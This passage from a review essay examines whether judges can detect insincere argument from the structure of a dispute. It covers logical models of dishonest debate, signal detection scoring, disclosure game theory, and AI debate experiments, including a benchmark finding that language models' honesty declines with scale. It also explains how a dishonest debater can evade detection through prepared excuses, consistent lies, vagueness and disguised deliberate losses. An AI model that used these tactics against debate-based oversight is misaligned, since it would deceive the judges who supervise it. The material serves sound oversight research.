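# Can judges detect insincere argument from the structure of a dispute?

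## What insincere argument is and how detecting it is measured

Insincere argument is argument for a position that the speaker does not believe. Competitive debaters do it when a draw gives them a side they would not have chosen. Advocates who doubt their clients and interviewees who hide their opinions do it too, as do AI systems when researchers instruct them to defend an answer they would otherwise reject. Logicians have tried to define the practice, and psychologists have tested whether people notice it. AI researchers have had a practical interest in it since 2018, because one proposal for supervising AI systems has a judge follow a dispute between two of them. All three groups want to know whether the course of an argument reveals that a speaker is insincere.

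An invented case shows some signs of insincerity that a judge might notice. A haulage company wants lorries to use an old bridge, and it sends an employee, Holt, to argue before a planning inspector that the bridge can carry them. Holt has read the inspection file and privately thinks the bridge cannot. She begins by praising the last inspection, which found the deck sound. Her opponent, Marsh, points out that the same inspection found corroded bearings, and Holt replies that the inspectors were in a hurry and nobody should rely on their report. Marsh asks whether any engineer has approved the bridge for thirty tonnes. Holt answers that lorries crossed it for decades. She readily concedes that the railings need paint and that the approach road is narrow, but she never concedes anything about the bearings, which are the central issue.

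Holt has shown all three suspected traces of insincerity. She contradicted herself about the inspection (inconsistency), dodged a direct question (evasion), and granted some points against her own side while holding back the ones that matter most (selective concession). She might still be sincere, because people who believe what they say also lose track of their earlier remarks, dodge questions they cannot answer, and concede only the faults they think are real. A feature of the exchange counts as a trace only if it is more common when speakers are insincere than when they are sincere.

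### Belief and truth

Holt argues that the bridge can carry lorries. Whether she believes this is separate from whether it is true, so there are four possible cases. If she believes it and the bridge can carry them, she is sincere and right. If she believes it and the bridge would fail, she is sincere but has made an honest error. If she disbelieves it and the bridge would fail, she is arguing insincerely for a falsehood, which is what most people picture when they think of lying. Finally, she may have misread the file and wrongly concluded that the bridge would fail, in which case she argues insincerely for a claim that is true. An inspector who correctly detects her insincerity and bans lorries for that reason makes the wrong decision about the bridge.

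Logicians treat single statements the same way. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) count a speaker as lying if she asserts something she believes to be false and intends her hearer to believe it, even if the statement turns out to be true. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, lists an intention to deceive among the philosophical conditions for a lie. Insincere argument is broader than lying because it does not require this intention. For example, a debater may believe none of her case, but she deceives nobody about her opinions if everyone at the tournament knows that the sides were assigned by a draw.

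Measurements on AI systems suggest that the distinction between honesty and accuracy matters in practice. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave language models tasks that pressured them to state something false. It then asked each model neutral questions about the same matter several times to establish what the model consistently treated as true, which counted as its belief. Honesty was measured by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would therefore have shown steady improvement and missed the decline in honesty.

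One-sidedness is also different from insincerity. A speaker can be sincere while presenting only the favourable evidence, so Marsh may talk only about bearings and mean every word. An assigned position, a side that someone else gives the speaker, does not prove insincerity either, because the company could have sent an employee who agreed with it.

### Three kinds of dishonesty

Insincere speakers have more than one way of going about it. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, separates three kinds of dishonesty. A liar asserts a claim p that she knows to be untrue, which he writes as

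utters(p) ∧ K(¬p),

where K stands for "the speaker knows that". The second kind is assertion without regard to truth, for which Caminada borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit". Here the speaker knows neither the claim nor its opposite:

utters(p) ∧ ¬K(p) ∧ ¬K(¬p).

In Caminada's third kind, which he calls deception, the speaker gives the hearer correct information but selects it so that the hearer will draw a conclusion the speaker knows is wrong. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, describe it as "hiding an argument that she knows". In a dispute, the hidden argument is typically a counterargument to the speaker's own case.

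Caminada's example is a fictitious bank, Hortis. Argument A is that Hortis is close to bankruptcy because of its mortgage-backed securities. Argument B, which attacks A, is that the state will rescue the bank because the finance minister has promised to. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the state does not have the money. Bob knows all three arguments and so ought to accept A. If he tells Alex, who knows only A, that A is wrong, he lies. He can also lead Alex to reject A by saying only true things, if he reports the minister's promise and keeps quiet about C. Alex asserts A without knowing the objections to it, and Caminada counts this as closer to bullshit than the same assertion from Bob. On this account, an assertion is closer to bullshit the less of the relevant argument the speaker knows.

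The three kinds of insincere argument should leave different signs in a transcript, if they leave any. A liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything else they say, so they may end up contradicting themselves. Someone who speaks without knowledge is likely to run out of replies when an opponent presses them. Withholding a counterargument may leave no sign until someone else raises it, because nothing in the transcript is false or contradictory.

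Sakama and colleagues later divided the third kind into withholding information, where the speaker stays silent, and the half-truth, where she says something true and lets it mislead. In their example, John tells Mary, whom he hopes to marry, that he has a permanent job, but does not mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. They class his remark as sincere communication in their logic because he believes what he says. This is a good reason to define insincere argument by whether the speaker believes the position she argues for, rather than whether she believes each sentence. Holt could argue for a conclusion she does not believe using only sentences she does believe, about decks, railings and decades of traffic.

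### Structure, and what the judge may do

The structure of a dispute is who makes, attacks, answers or concedes each point, who leaves it unanswered, and in what order. It excludes outside facts and demeanour, such as tone of voice, gaze and hesitation. An inspector who has crawled under the bridge can reject Holt's claim without learning anything about her sincerity. Structure is not entirely separate from content, since spotting a contradiction requires understanding both sentences. But a judge who works from structure compares parts of the exchange with one another rather than with outside facts.

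Experimenters have to keep judges from relying on cues unrelated to the argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran written debates in which one side had to defend a wrong answer. The dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the researchers withheld each pair of speeches until both were finished. Otherwise, judges could have used writing time as a clue to which debater was dishonest.

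Detection also depends on whether the judge can ask questions. A judge who only reads or watches depends on what the parties choose to say and what the opponent thinks to ask. A judge who can ask questions can look for what was left out. The inspector might ask Holt what is in the file about the bearings, and then whether she relies on that file. Cross-examination means asking a party questions like these about her own earlier statements to test whether her answers are consistent. It is the most obvious hope against a speaker whose every sentence is true.

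### Debate and consultancy

Much of the recent evidence comes from two experimental set-ups. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides who won. Each system tries only to win, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In most later experiments, researchers assign the two systems opposite answers, one correct, and the judge knows less than the systems do.

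Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison. In consultancy, one expert argues for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, and the judge questions the expert without an opponent there. Their experts, some human and some AI, had read a long story that the judge had not, and could quote short passages from it. In both set-ups, the judge could comment and ask questions in every round and decided when to stop.

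Such experiments usually score judges by how often they pick the correct answer. This measures how well judges find the truth, which can differ a good deal from how well they spot insincerity. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that most experiments treat defending the wrong answer as lying. A system assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and could then argue as well as its opponent. To know which debater is insincere, the experimenter has to measure what each one believes before assigning the sides.

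Experiments also need to measure what the judge believes before the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that a judge who gives the right answer afterwards may have known it already. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), consultancy can look artificially weak when the rules force the consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse. Such an experiment tests the judge against insincerity that the experimenter created, so it is better suited to studying detection than to deciding which method to use in practice.

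### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge hears many speakers, one at a time, and flags those who seem insincere. The hit rate is the share of insincere speakers the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sincere speakers flagged. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who flags everybody has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals, combines the two. It supposes that each speaker leaves the judge with an impression of insincerity, stronger or weaker, and that the judge flags any speaker whose impression passes some threshold. Impressions of insincere speakers form one bell curve and impressions of sincere speakers another, and the two overlap. The measure d-prime is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory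 measures*, give the formula

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left. A d-prime of zero means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds of speaker apart.

A judge who flags 60% of insincere speakers and 50% of sincere ones has a d-prime of about 0.25, since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.50) is zero. Such a weak judge is plausible, because people generally detect lies at little better than chance. A judge who flags 93% of insincere speakers and 31% of sincere ones has a d-prime of 2.

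D-prime separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to accuse, provided the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Our weak judge could become more cautious and flag only 10% of sincere speakers. With d-prime still at 0.25, the hit rate would drop to about 15%.

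The probability that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of speakers who are insincere. Suppose one in ten is. Among 1,000 speakers, the judge flags 60 of the 100 who are insincere and 450 of the 900 who are sincere. Of the 510 flagged speakers, about 12% are insincere, which is barely above the 10% base rate. The stricter threshold helps little, since it produces about 15 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so about 14% are correct. If half of all speakers were insincere, as experimenters often arrange, about 55% of the flags at the original threshold would be correct, even though the judge would be no better at telling sincere speakers from insincere ones.

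Now suppose that the judge knows that exactly one of two speakers is insincere and must say which. No threshold is needed, because the judge can compare the two impressions and pick the stronger. Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for the expected proportion of correct choices is

Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ reverses z and turns a point on the curve back into a proportion. With d-prime at 0.25 this comes to about 57%. The formula again assumes normal curves of equal width, and a judge with no prior leaning towards, say, whoever speaks last. It also treats the two impressions as independent, which is doubtful for a real dispute, where a clumsy question from one party can make the other look evasive.

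So the same judge, with the same modest ability, is right about 12% of flagged speakers in one setting and 57% of pairs in another. Percentages from different experiments cannot be compared without knowing how many speakers were insincere and what the judge knew about that number. The 57% figure also assumes that exactly one party in each pair is insincere. A debate in which exactly one answer is false does not guarantee this, since both debaters may believe their answers, or neither may.

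There are two questions to ask of any experiment or model. The first is whether traces exist, meaning whether contradiction, evasion or selective concession is more common among speakers who do not believe their case. Answering it requires independent knowledge of what the speakers believe, but no judge. The second is whether judges can use the traces, which requires a d-prime above zero when the judge has only the structure of the dispute to go on. Takahashi and Yokohama make a similar distinction in their model. They call an argument dishonest if the speaker herself would not accept it given everything she knows, and suspicious if it looks that way given what the hearer thinks she knows. Either can occur without the other. Holt may hide the bearings from an inspector who does not know she has read the file, and an honest engineer may look suspicious to an inspector who wrongly thinks he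 has read it.

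## Logical models of a debate with a dishonest party

Logicians who model disputes usually start from the argumentation framework, an abstraction Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. It leaves out what the arguments are about, so it comes close to describing only the structure of a dispute. Logicians use it to work out which arguments a reasonable person should accept.

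One common method labels each argument. An argument is *in* (accepted) if every argument that attacks it is out. It is *out* (rejected) if at least one argument that attacks it is in. Otherwise it is *undecided*. An argument that nothing attacks is therefore in.

These three arguments come from the dispute about the bridge. Holt argues that the bridge is sound because the last inspection found the deck sound (A). Marsh replies that the same inspection found corroded bearings (B). Holt answers that the inspectors were in a hurry and nobody should rely on their report (C). B attacks A. C attacks B, but it also attacks Holt's own argument A, because both rely on the inspection report. Nothing attacks C, so C is in and both A and B are out.

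Now suppose Marsh backs up B with photographs showing that the inspectors did their work properly. B and C then attack each other. The rules allow a labelling in which B is in and C is out, or the reverse. Most of the models below use the *grounded* labelling, which accepts as few arguments as the rules permit. Here it leaves all three arguments undecided.

### Sakama's debate game

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) used such frameworks to model a debate between two players who may argue dishonestly to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) rebuilt the game with arguments made of explicit rules and facts. One player opens with a claim, and then the players take turns. Each must defeat the previous argument or lose. Each player stores the opponent's arguments separately from her own beliefs and may use them to build replies.

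Many of the rules have exceptions. For example, a witness provides evidence unless something shows that the witness is not credible. A player may rely on such a rule as long as she knows of nothing that triggers the exception.

In Sakama's example, a prosecutor claims that a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that he is not guilty because there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness who saw the suspect on the night of the crime, which defeats the defence's assumption that there is no evidence. The defence answers that the testimony is not credible because it was dark. This reply combines the defence's own knowledge that it was dark with what it has just learned from the prosecutor about the witness. In the first version of the example, the prosecutor has no answer and loses.

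In the second version, the prosecutor also knows that the victim's apartment had a light, that a light means it was not dark unless the light was broken, and that the light was broken. The prosecutor claims anyway that it was not dark, because the witness saw the suspect under the light. The prosecutor does not believe this claim, but it defeats the defence's last argument.

Players can build claims only from rules and facts that they already hold or have heard from the opponent, so they cannot invent facts. The prosecutor is dishonest in ignoring one of these facts, the broken light. Sakama showed that every claim in the game is honest if neither player's rules contain an "unless", so dishonest claims depend on assuming that no exception applies.

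Sakama grades claims by how they relate to the speaker's beliefs, which may fit more than one possible state of the world. In each example in the table, someone says that a shop is open because today is not a holiday.

| Grade | Relation to the speaker's beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | She believes the conclusion for the reason she gives | She thinks the shop opens except on holidays, and knows of no holiday today |
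| Misleading | She believes the conclusion, but for another reason | She knows that today is a holiday and that this shop opens on holidays too |
| Incredible | The conclusion holds in some of the pictures that fit her beliefs, but not in all | She thinks that either today is an ordinary day and the shop is open, or it is a holiday, and cannot tell which |
| Incorrect | Her beliefs never support the conclusion, but do not rule it out | She knows that today is a holiday, and has no idea whether the shop is open |
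| False | The conclusion contradicts her beliefs | She knows that today is a holiday and that the shop is shut |

The prosecutor's claim about the light is incorrect rather than false on this scale, because the prosecutor knows that the reason given for it fails but has only the defence's word that it was dark. The distinction between incorrect and false claims roughly matches Caminada's distinction between bullshit and lying.

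A player counts as honest only if every claim she makes is credible. In Sakama's view, a player who cannot win honestly should stay as close to her beliefs as she can, preferring an incredible claim to an incorrect one and an incorrect claim to a false one. Misleading claims do not help a player win, because a player who believes the conclusion can always make a credible claim for it instead.

Sakama also proved that an honest player wins if the opponent's knowledge is a proper subset of her own. A credible claim withstands every attack the speaker could make from what she knows, and such an opponent knows nothing else to attack it with. A better-informed player with a claim to defend therefore has no need to be dishonest. The result is much less useful to a judge, because it does not predict who will win when each side knows something the other does not. It also concerns what the players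 believe, which may be mistaken, so an honest player who is guaranteed to win may still be defending a false claim.

### Catching a speaker who contradicts herself

The 2012 paper also proposes a way for a player to detect an opponent's dishonesty, which Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019) describe in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*. Under this rule, a player has been deceptive if a chain of an odd number of attacks leads from one argument the player has put forward as acceptable to another, and the same player originally put forward every argument in the chain.

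The odd number matters because attacks along a chain cancel in pairs. With one attack, the two arguments conflict. With two, the first argument defends the last by defeating its attacker. With three, the first and last arguments conflict again. Holt breaks the rule with a chain of one attack, since her remark about the hurried inspectors attacks her own opening argument.

Sakama's abstract and the account by Arisaka and colleagues show that he offered a rule for detecting dishonesty, although Kokusho and Takahashi write in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* that he did not formalise detection. Takahashi and Yokohama make the narrower and fairer criticism that Sakama's game has no moves for accusing an opponent of lying or for answering the accusation.

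Sakama's rule relies more on structure than any other method in this literature. Anyone who can see which arguments conflict can apply it to a transcript without knowing anything about the speaker's mind. But it would not catch the prosecutor in Sakama's own example. The prosecutor claims that the suspect is guilty, that a witness saw him, and that it was not dark. These claims do not conflict with each other, and the prosecutor never mentions that the light was broken, which would defeat the claim that it was not dark.

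Arisaka and colleagues use the party game Mafia to show that the rule can flag an honest player and miss a liar. In their example, the three remaining players are a killer, a detective who knows everybody's role, and a civilian who knows only his own. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer, but after hearing the other two argue, he may accuse the real killer instead. The rule then classifies him as a deceiver because his two accusations conflict, even though he changed his mind honestly. Meanwhile, the killer says that he is the detective and that the real detective is the killer. These lies are consistent with each other. He would contradict himself only by announcing that he is the killer, which he has no reason to do.

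A liar who contradicts himself can also pretend to have changed his mind. If he has to admit something that defeats his earlier argument, he can claim that the two arguments attack each other, and that he used to find the first more plausible but now prefers the second. The honest civilian would say the same. Insincere speakers could still contradict themselves more often, but a judge cannot use the rule to tell whether a particular contradiction comes from lying or from a real change of mind.

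Liars who invent facts have more to keep track of. Heidenreich describes a model by Sklar and colleagues in which a lying program adds premises it does not believe and must remember what it has told each conversation partner to avoid contradicting itself. In a long dispute, this would be hard for a person but mostly routine for a program with a good memory.

### Dishonest moves and suspicious moves

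Takahashi and Yokohama address the case that Sakama's rule misses, where the speaker withholds the argument that would defeat her own. They give each party two argumentation frameworks, one containing the arguments she knows and the other modelling what she thinks her opponent knows. An argument is dishonest if it is not labelled *in* within the speaker's own framework, and suspicious if it is not labelled *in* within the listener's model of her.

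A party in a dialogue can assert an argument, challenge her opponent, or give an excuse. She challenges the opponent by naming an objection that, according to her model, the opponent knows and has ignored. If she is challenged, she must reply at once with an excuse, which is Takahashi and Yokohama's term for an argument that attacks the objection. If she has none, the dialogue ends and she counts as dishonest, whether or not she was.

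In their example, a student named Alice wants Bob to join her in Professor Charlie's laboratory. Alice likes strict professors but knows that Bob does not. She tells him they should apply because Charlie is generous. Bob replies that she knows Charlie is strict and should not try to persuade him by hiding it.

The outcome depends on Alice's excuse. She might say that Charlie cannot be strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. Bob answers that he has heard of many students failing. Alice knows this too and has no reply, so she counts as dishonest.

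She could have given a better excuse by admitting that Charlie is strict and arguing that Bob should apply anyway because Charlie's connections would help his career. She believes this, and Bob knows nothing against it, so it would have cleared her opening argument of suspicion. Her opening argument was in fact honest by the definition, because although she knew the objection that Charlie is strict, she also knew an answer to it that she accepted. In the first version of the dialogue, it stays under suspicion because she defended it with a dishonest argument.

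In a third version, Alice starts with the story about her grade, and Bob mentions the failed students. This time she replies that the failures are only a rumour, since she saw on the notice board that everyone had passed. Alice knows an argument that defeats this, but Bob is not aware that she knows it. Everything she has said is now accepted in his model, so he has no grounds to suspect her, although both of her moves were dishonest.

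### What it means to have no answer

Takahashi and Yokohama prove two results about challenges. The first, Proposition 1, is that a speaker whose challenged argument was honest always has an honest excuse. An honest argument is "in" (accepted) under the speaker's own framework, so every argument that attacks it there is "out". The listener's objection attacks it in his model of her framework. That model is contained in her real framework, so the objection attacks it there too and must be out. An argument is out only if an accepted argument attacks it, so the speaker accepts some argument that attacks the objection. That argument is her excuse, and it is honest because she accepts it.

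So if a speaker really has no excuse, the challenged argument was dishonest. This is the strongest link between structure and sincerity in any of these models, because a judge could see from the transcript that a challenge went unanswered.

Proposition 2 limits what a judge can learn when the speaker does answer. The dispute forms a tree, with the main claim at the root, objections to it on the next level, answers to those objections on the level after that, and so on. The speaker plans one answer to each objection she might face. If her plan has an answer wherever the listener's model of her would otherwise end on an unanswered objection, she can clear every suspicion. She does not have to believe these answers, so a dishonest speaker with enough arguments to draw on can pass as well as an honest one.

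A challenge is therefore a one-sided test. In theory its false-alarm rate is zero, since an honest speaker can always answer. Its hit rate could be anything, because it depends on how many answers dishonest speakers have ready. A challenge can expose a poorly prepared liar but may miss a well-informed one, which makes it less useful to a judge facing an expert.

### When the listener misjudges what the speaker knows

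Proposition 1 requires the listener's model to be contained in the speaker's real framework, meaning that Bob must never credit Alice with knowing something she does not know. Takahashi and Yokohama defend this assumption by arguing that everyone knows common sense and widely known facts, and they leave models without it for later work.

The assumption fails easily. Suppose Alice has never heard that Charlie is strict and sincerely recommends him as generous. Bob wrongly believes she knows Charlie's reputation and accuses her of hiding it. The objection is new to her and she has no argument against it, so she counts as dishonest under the protocol. She cannot give the natural honest reply that she had not heard this, because an excuse has to attack the objection itself.

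The opposite mistake, crediting a speaker with too little knowledge, lets dishonest moves go undetected. If Bob does not realise that Alice has an argument against her own story about the notice board, he has no reason to question that story.

A cautious listener could start with an empty model of the speaker and add only what comes up in the dialogue. The model would then contain only what the speaker has said or heard, which satisfies the condition in Proposition 1. Kokusho and Takahashi found in simulations that a party who starts with an empty model can still expose an opponent. Once she has stated an objection, she knows that the opponent has heard it and can later challenge him for ignoring it. This version of the test seems to me the closest to judging sincerity from structure alone.

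However, it prevents the listener from challenging a speaker about something that nobody has mentioned. It also assumes that both parties agree on which arguments conflict, but a sincere speaker may hear an objection without noticing that it defeats her case.

Arisaka and colleagues rely even more heavily on the listener's model of the speaker. Their method compares the speaker's public claims with what the listener thinks the speaker privately accepts. The listener works out which arguments are acceptable on the public record and which are acceptable in his model of the speaker, where known facts override guesses and bluffs. He then compares the two results only for the arguments the speaker has just announced. If the results have nothing in common, he concludes that the speaker is deceiving him.

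In the Mafia game, the killer announces that he is the detective and that the real detective is the killer. Both claims are acceptable on the public record. The detective knows that the killer knows his own role, so neither claim is acceptable in her model of him, and she detects the deception. The civilian hears the same words but cannot detect it, because he does not know anyone else's role and so lacks the knowledge the detective has from outside the exchange.

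The killer can keep even the detective from reaching a verdict. Arisaka and colleagues point out that he could counter her with a vague claim that contradicts no fact he knows. He cannot be sure that the game has a detective, so it is always somewhat plausible that she is bluffing. Their model lowers a player's trustworthiness when someone catches him deceiving, which makes vagueness especially attractive to a player who expects to meet the same people again.

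### Simulated debates

Kokusho and Takahashi ran the strict-professor model on a computer in 2018. They generated disputes between a persuader and a listener, each with fewer than 20 arguments arranged as a tree. One party knew all the arguments and the other knew about half. One party, not always the better-informed one, also had a substantial model of what the other knew, while the other began with no such model. They tried 50 cases for each of the four combinations and played out every dialogue the rules allowed. They counted a case as a win for the persuader if she won at least as many of its dialogues as she lost.

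Being allowed to be dishonest made little difference to how often the speaker came out ahead. When she knew more and had the model of her opponent, she came out ahead in 36% of cases if she could be dishonest and 32% if she had to be honest. When she knew more but the listener had the model, the figures were 62% and 60%. When she knew less, both were 40%. The largest gap is two cases out of 50, and Kokusho and Takahashi report no significant difference.

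In two cases studied closely, the listener could be dishonest. An honest persuader never exposed him in either case. A persuader who could also be dishonest exposed him in 22 dialogues (2%) of one case and two dialogues (about 7%) of the other, because her extra arguments gave her more chances to expose him. Both cases were hand-picked, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often detection would succeed in general.

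Because the simulations count every permitted dialogue equally, they describe players who choose their moves more or less at random. A skilled liar would pick the few lines of argument that keep her safe, and the simulations do not measure how well she would do. They also do not establish whether a good model of the opponent helps. The persuader did worse when she had one, but Kokusho and Takahashi attribute this to differences in the arguments that the listeners happened to know.

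### Hard choices and deliberate losses

*Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) surveys games in which each party decides which of its private arguments to reveal. In one example, an accused man explains that his identity card was at the murder scene because someone had stolen it. The prosecutor then says that only he was near the scene, and he replies that he was at a certain facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the card cannot have been stolen. The prosecutor could expose the lie only because she knew the facility's rules and her claim about the scene had led him to mention the facility.

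Finding the right move is hard in general. Even deciding whether a player has a set of arguments that would win the current turn is NP-hard or worse, so no known method stays fast as the number of arguments grows. Finding a strategy that beats every possible reply is PSPACE-complete, even when the player knows all the opponent's arguments. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. A good model of the speaker may therefore be of limited use to a questioner who cannot work out how to exploit it.

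Governatori and colleagues do not regard hiding a counterargument as dishonest. A player who knows an objection to her own argument does not know whether her opponent has a further argument that would defeat that objection, so calling her dishonest for keeping quiet seems harsh to them. Takahashi and Yokohama would call her dishonest because they judge her by the arguments she has. Their definition is more useful to a judge who wants to know whether a speaker believes her position, although it treats ordinary advocacy as deceit.

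The survey also covers a different kind of insincerity, in which a representative secretly helps the other side to win. An auditor could look for this by setting standards of play, such as requiring a player to make an effective move if she has one, and to use no more arguments than the move needs. The auditor can check the second standard from the public record, but can check the first only by seeing the player's private arguments, because a transcript alone does not show whether a player who fell silent was withholding an answer.

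No set of fair standards would catch every deliberate loss. Governatori and colleagues describe a game in which a player can attack the opponent's main argument in two ways, one of which wins and the other loses. An honest player does not know what replies the opponent has, so she cannot tell which attack is better, and no fair standard could require her to choose either. A bribed player can choose the losing attack and look exactly like an honest player who guessed wrong. Governatori and colleagues rely instead on the fact that in many versions of the game, planning a disguised loss takes more computation than playing honestly. This is only a worst-case result, so a dispute with a dozen arguments may still be easy to rig.

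## Game-theoretic models of concession and of consistent lying

The logical models explain little about concession. Alice admitted that her professor was strict only after Bob accused her of hiding it, but speakers often volunteer weaknesses that nobody has raised. Economists have tried to explain why with models in which the speaker predicts how the judge will interpret each possible report, and the judge predicts how the speaker will choose one. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

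### Why a biased expert concedes

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda 2006, a working paper published in 2011) models an expert who advises a judge on a choice between two options, Right and Left. (It shares only its title with the survey by Governatori and colleagues.) Each argument favours one option, and the judge wants to know what share of all the arguments favours Right. The expert can prove each argument he discloses but not that he has disclosed them all, and the judge does not know how many there are. An honest expert discloses every argument. A biased expert wants the judge to choose Right regardless of the arguments, and he can hide arguments but cannot invent or distort them.

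A biased expert learns to concede some points, because conceding nothing makes him look biased. Suppose an honest expert knows ten arguments, each equally likely to favour Left or Right, and reports them all. All ten will favour Right in only one case out of 1,024. A biased expert who favours Right, knows twenty such arguments and hides those for Left will also report ten to nothing whenever his arguments split evenly, which happens about 18% of the time. If the two kinds of expert were equally common, a report of ten to nothing would be about 180 times as likely to come from the biased one.

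Dziuda proves that biased experts sometimes concede points in every equilibrium. If they never did, the judge would distrust one-sided reports but fully trust a report with one tiny concession, because only honest experts would send it. Biased experts would therefore start making tiny concessions. But if a small concession always earned more trust than none, every biased expert with something to concede would concede it, and only experts with nothing to concede would send one-sided reports. The judge would then believe those reports completely, and biased experts would go back to sending them. In equilibrium, therefore, the judge draws the same conclusion from a report with no concessions as from one with a few.

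In a small example, an expert has six arguments for letting lorries use a bridge. The number against is 0, 2, 6 or 18, each equally likely, so the true share in favour is 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%. Half of all experts are honest and half are biased in favour of lorries.

If the biased experts conceded nothing, the judge's best estimate would be 70% after a one-sided report and 75% after a report with two arguments against, so a biased expert would do better to concede two. If every biased expert who could concede two did so, the estimate after that report would fall to 56%, and the estimate after a one-sided report would rise to 100%. The two reports lead to the same estimate if biased experts with two arguments against disclose both, those with six disclose two 40% of the time and otherwise hide all six, and those with eighteen hide them all.

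| Arguments against, as reported | Judge's estimate of the share in favour | Chance that the expert is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 28% |
| 2 | 71% | 42% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 18 | 25% | 100% |

In Dziuda's general solution, the most that a biased expert with R favourable arguments will concede is the number λ for which

R / (R + λ) = the judge's estimate after any report with R arguments in favour and at most λ against.

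In the example λ is about 2.5, so he may disclose two unfavourable arguments but never six.

### What a concession reveals

When the expert in the example concedes two unfavourable arguments, the chance that he is honest rises from 28% to 42%, but the judge learns nothing about the bridge. Dziuda explains that two effects cancel. Fewer unfavourable arguments mean a better case if the report is complete, but they mean that the expert has hidden more if it is incomplete. Unless the report is balanced enough to prove honesty, the judge should base her estimate of the bridge only on the number of favourable arguments, which both kinds of expert disclose in full.

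A concession proves honesty only if it leaves the speaker worse off than hiding the point would have. An expert who reports six arguments on each side is certainly honest, because doing so lowers the judge's estimate from 71% to 50%, which no biased expert would do.

Bias is also different from insincerity. A biased expert who knows no arguments against lorries may believe everything he argues. The clearly insincere expert knows eighteen arguments against lorries and still recommends them. He concedes nothing in the equilibrium above, though in other equilibria he concedes two points up to 18% of the time. Conceding nothing is therefore still a sign of insincerity in this example, even though it does not help the judge decide about the bridge.

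The result that biased experts always concede something depends on their being able to make very small concessions, which Dziuda allows by treating the number of arguments as continuous. If the case with eighteen arguments against is removed from the example, a one-sided report is worth 81% and a report with two concessions is worth 75%, so a biased expert concedes nothing.

Dziuda's model also gives every argument equal weight. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) objects that models with only two kinds of signal are poorly suited to studying how selective a speaker is. This matters for selective concessions like Holt's. She conceded the railings and the approach road but not the bearings, which the model would treat as two points conceded out of three. A judge who counts concessions without weighing them would be easier to fool than the model suggests.

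### Who there is to imitate

Dziuda's result depends on the assumption that some experts disclose everything and that a biased expert can imitate them. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, says the biased expert's concessions disappear as honest experts become very rare. Dziuda's working paper, however, proves that the amount a biased expert can safely concede does not shrink to zero. It also proves that he concedes less when honest experts are more common, because the judge is then readier to trust a one-sided report. Both papers may be right. If almost no experts are honest, a biased expert could still concede a little without loss, but he would seldom need to.

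Few real advocates resemble the honest expert, since even a sincere advocate may present only one side. If the judge knows that someone else assigned both parties their positions, she expects neither to volunteer everything, and conceding a point does less to make a speaker look honest.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw several pieces of evidence and showed a few of them to a receiver, who had to estimate a hidden value. The sender earned more if the estimate was high. Most senders showed their most favourable evidence. A minority did so only when the hidden value was high, and otherwise held back favourable evidence that would have misled the receiver. Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more evidence to choose from, but their estimates were still too high. The results suggest that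 some people avoid misleading others even when they could earn more by misleading them. The experiment does not test Dziuda's model, because none of its senders were bound to disclose everything.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, gave senders either one or two secret numbers between 1 and 5, which they could reveal or hide but not misreport. With one number, senders revealed 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. With two, they revealed 33.4%, because they expected that hiding only one number would arouse suspicion. It did not, and receivers still guessed that a hidden number was about average. "Evasive answers, concessions and what they reveal" covers how audiences respond to concessions in ordinary argument.

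Dziuda shows that a judge makes better choices when she is less uncertain about how many arguments there are, and that if she knows the number exactly, the expert discloses everything. She may therefore do better with a less knowledgeable expert if he is likely to be biased, because she has a clearer idea of how much he could be hiding.

An opponent can help too. Dziuda cites a 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts that two experts with opposite interests together reveal everything. But in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which each party chooses what evidence to disclose, and find that cross-examination meant to show that the other side withheld something makes the court's decisions worse unless there are safeguards.

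### Questionnaires that are hard to fake

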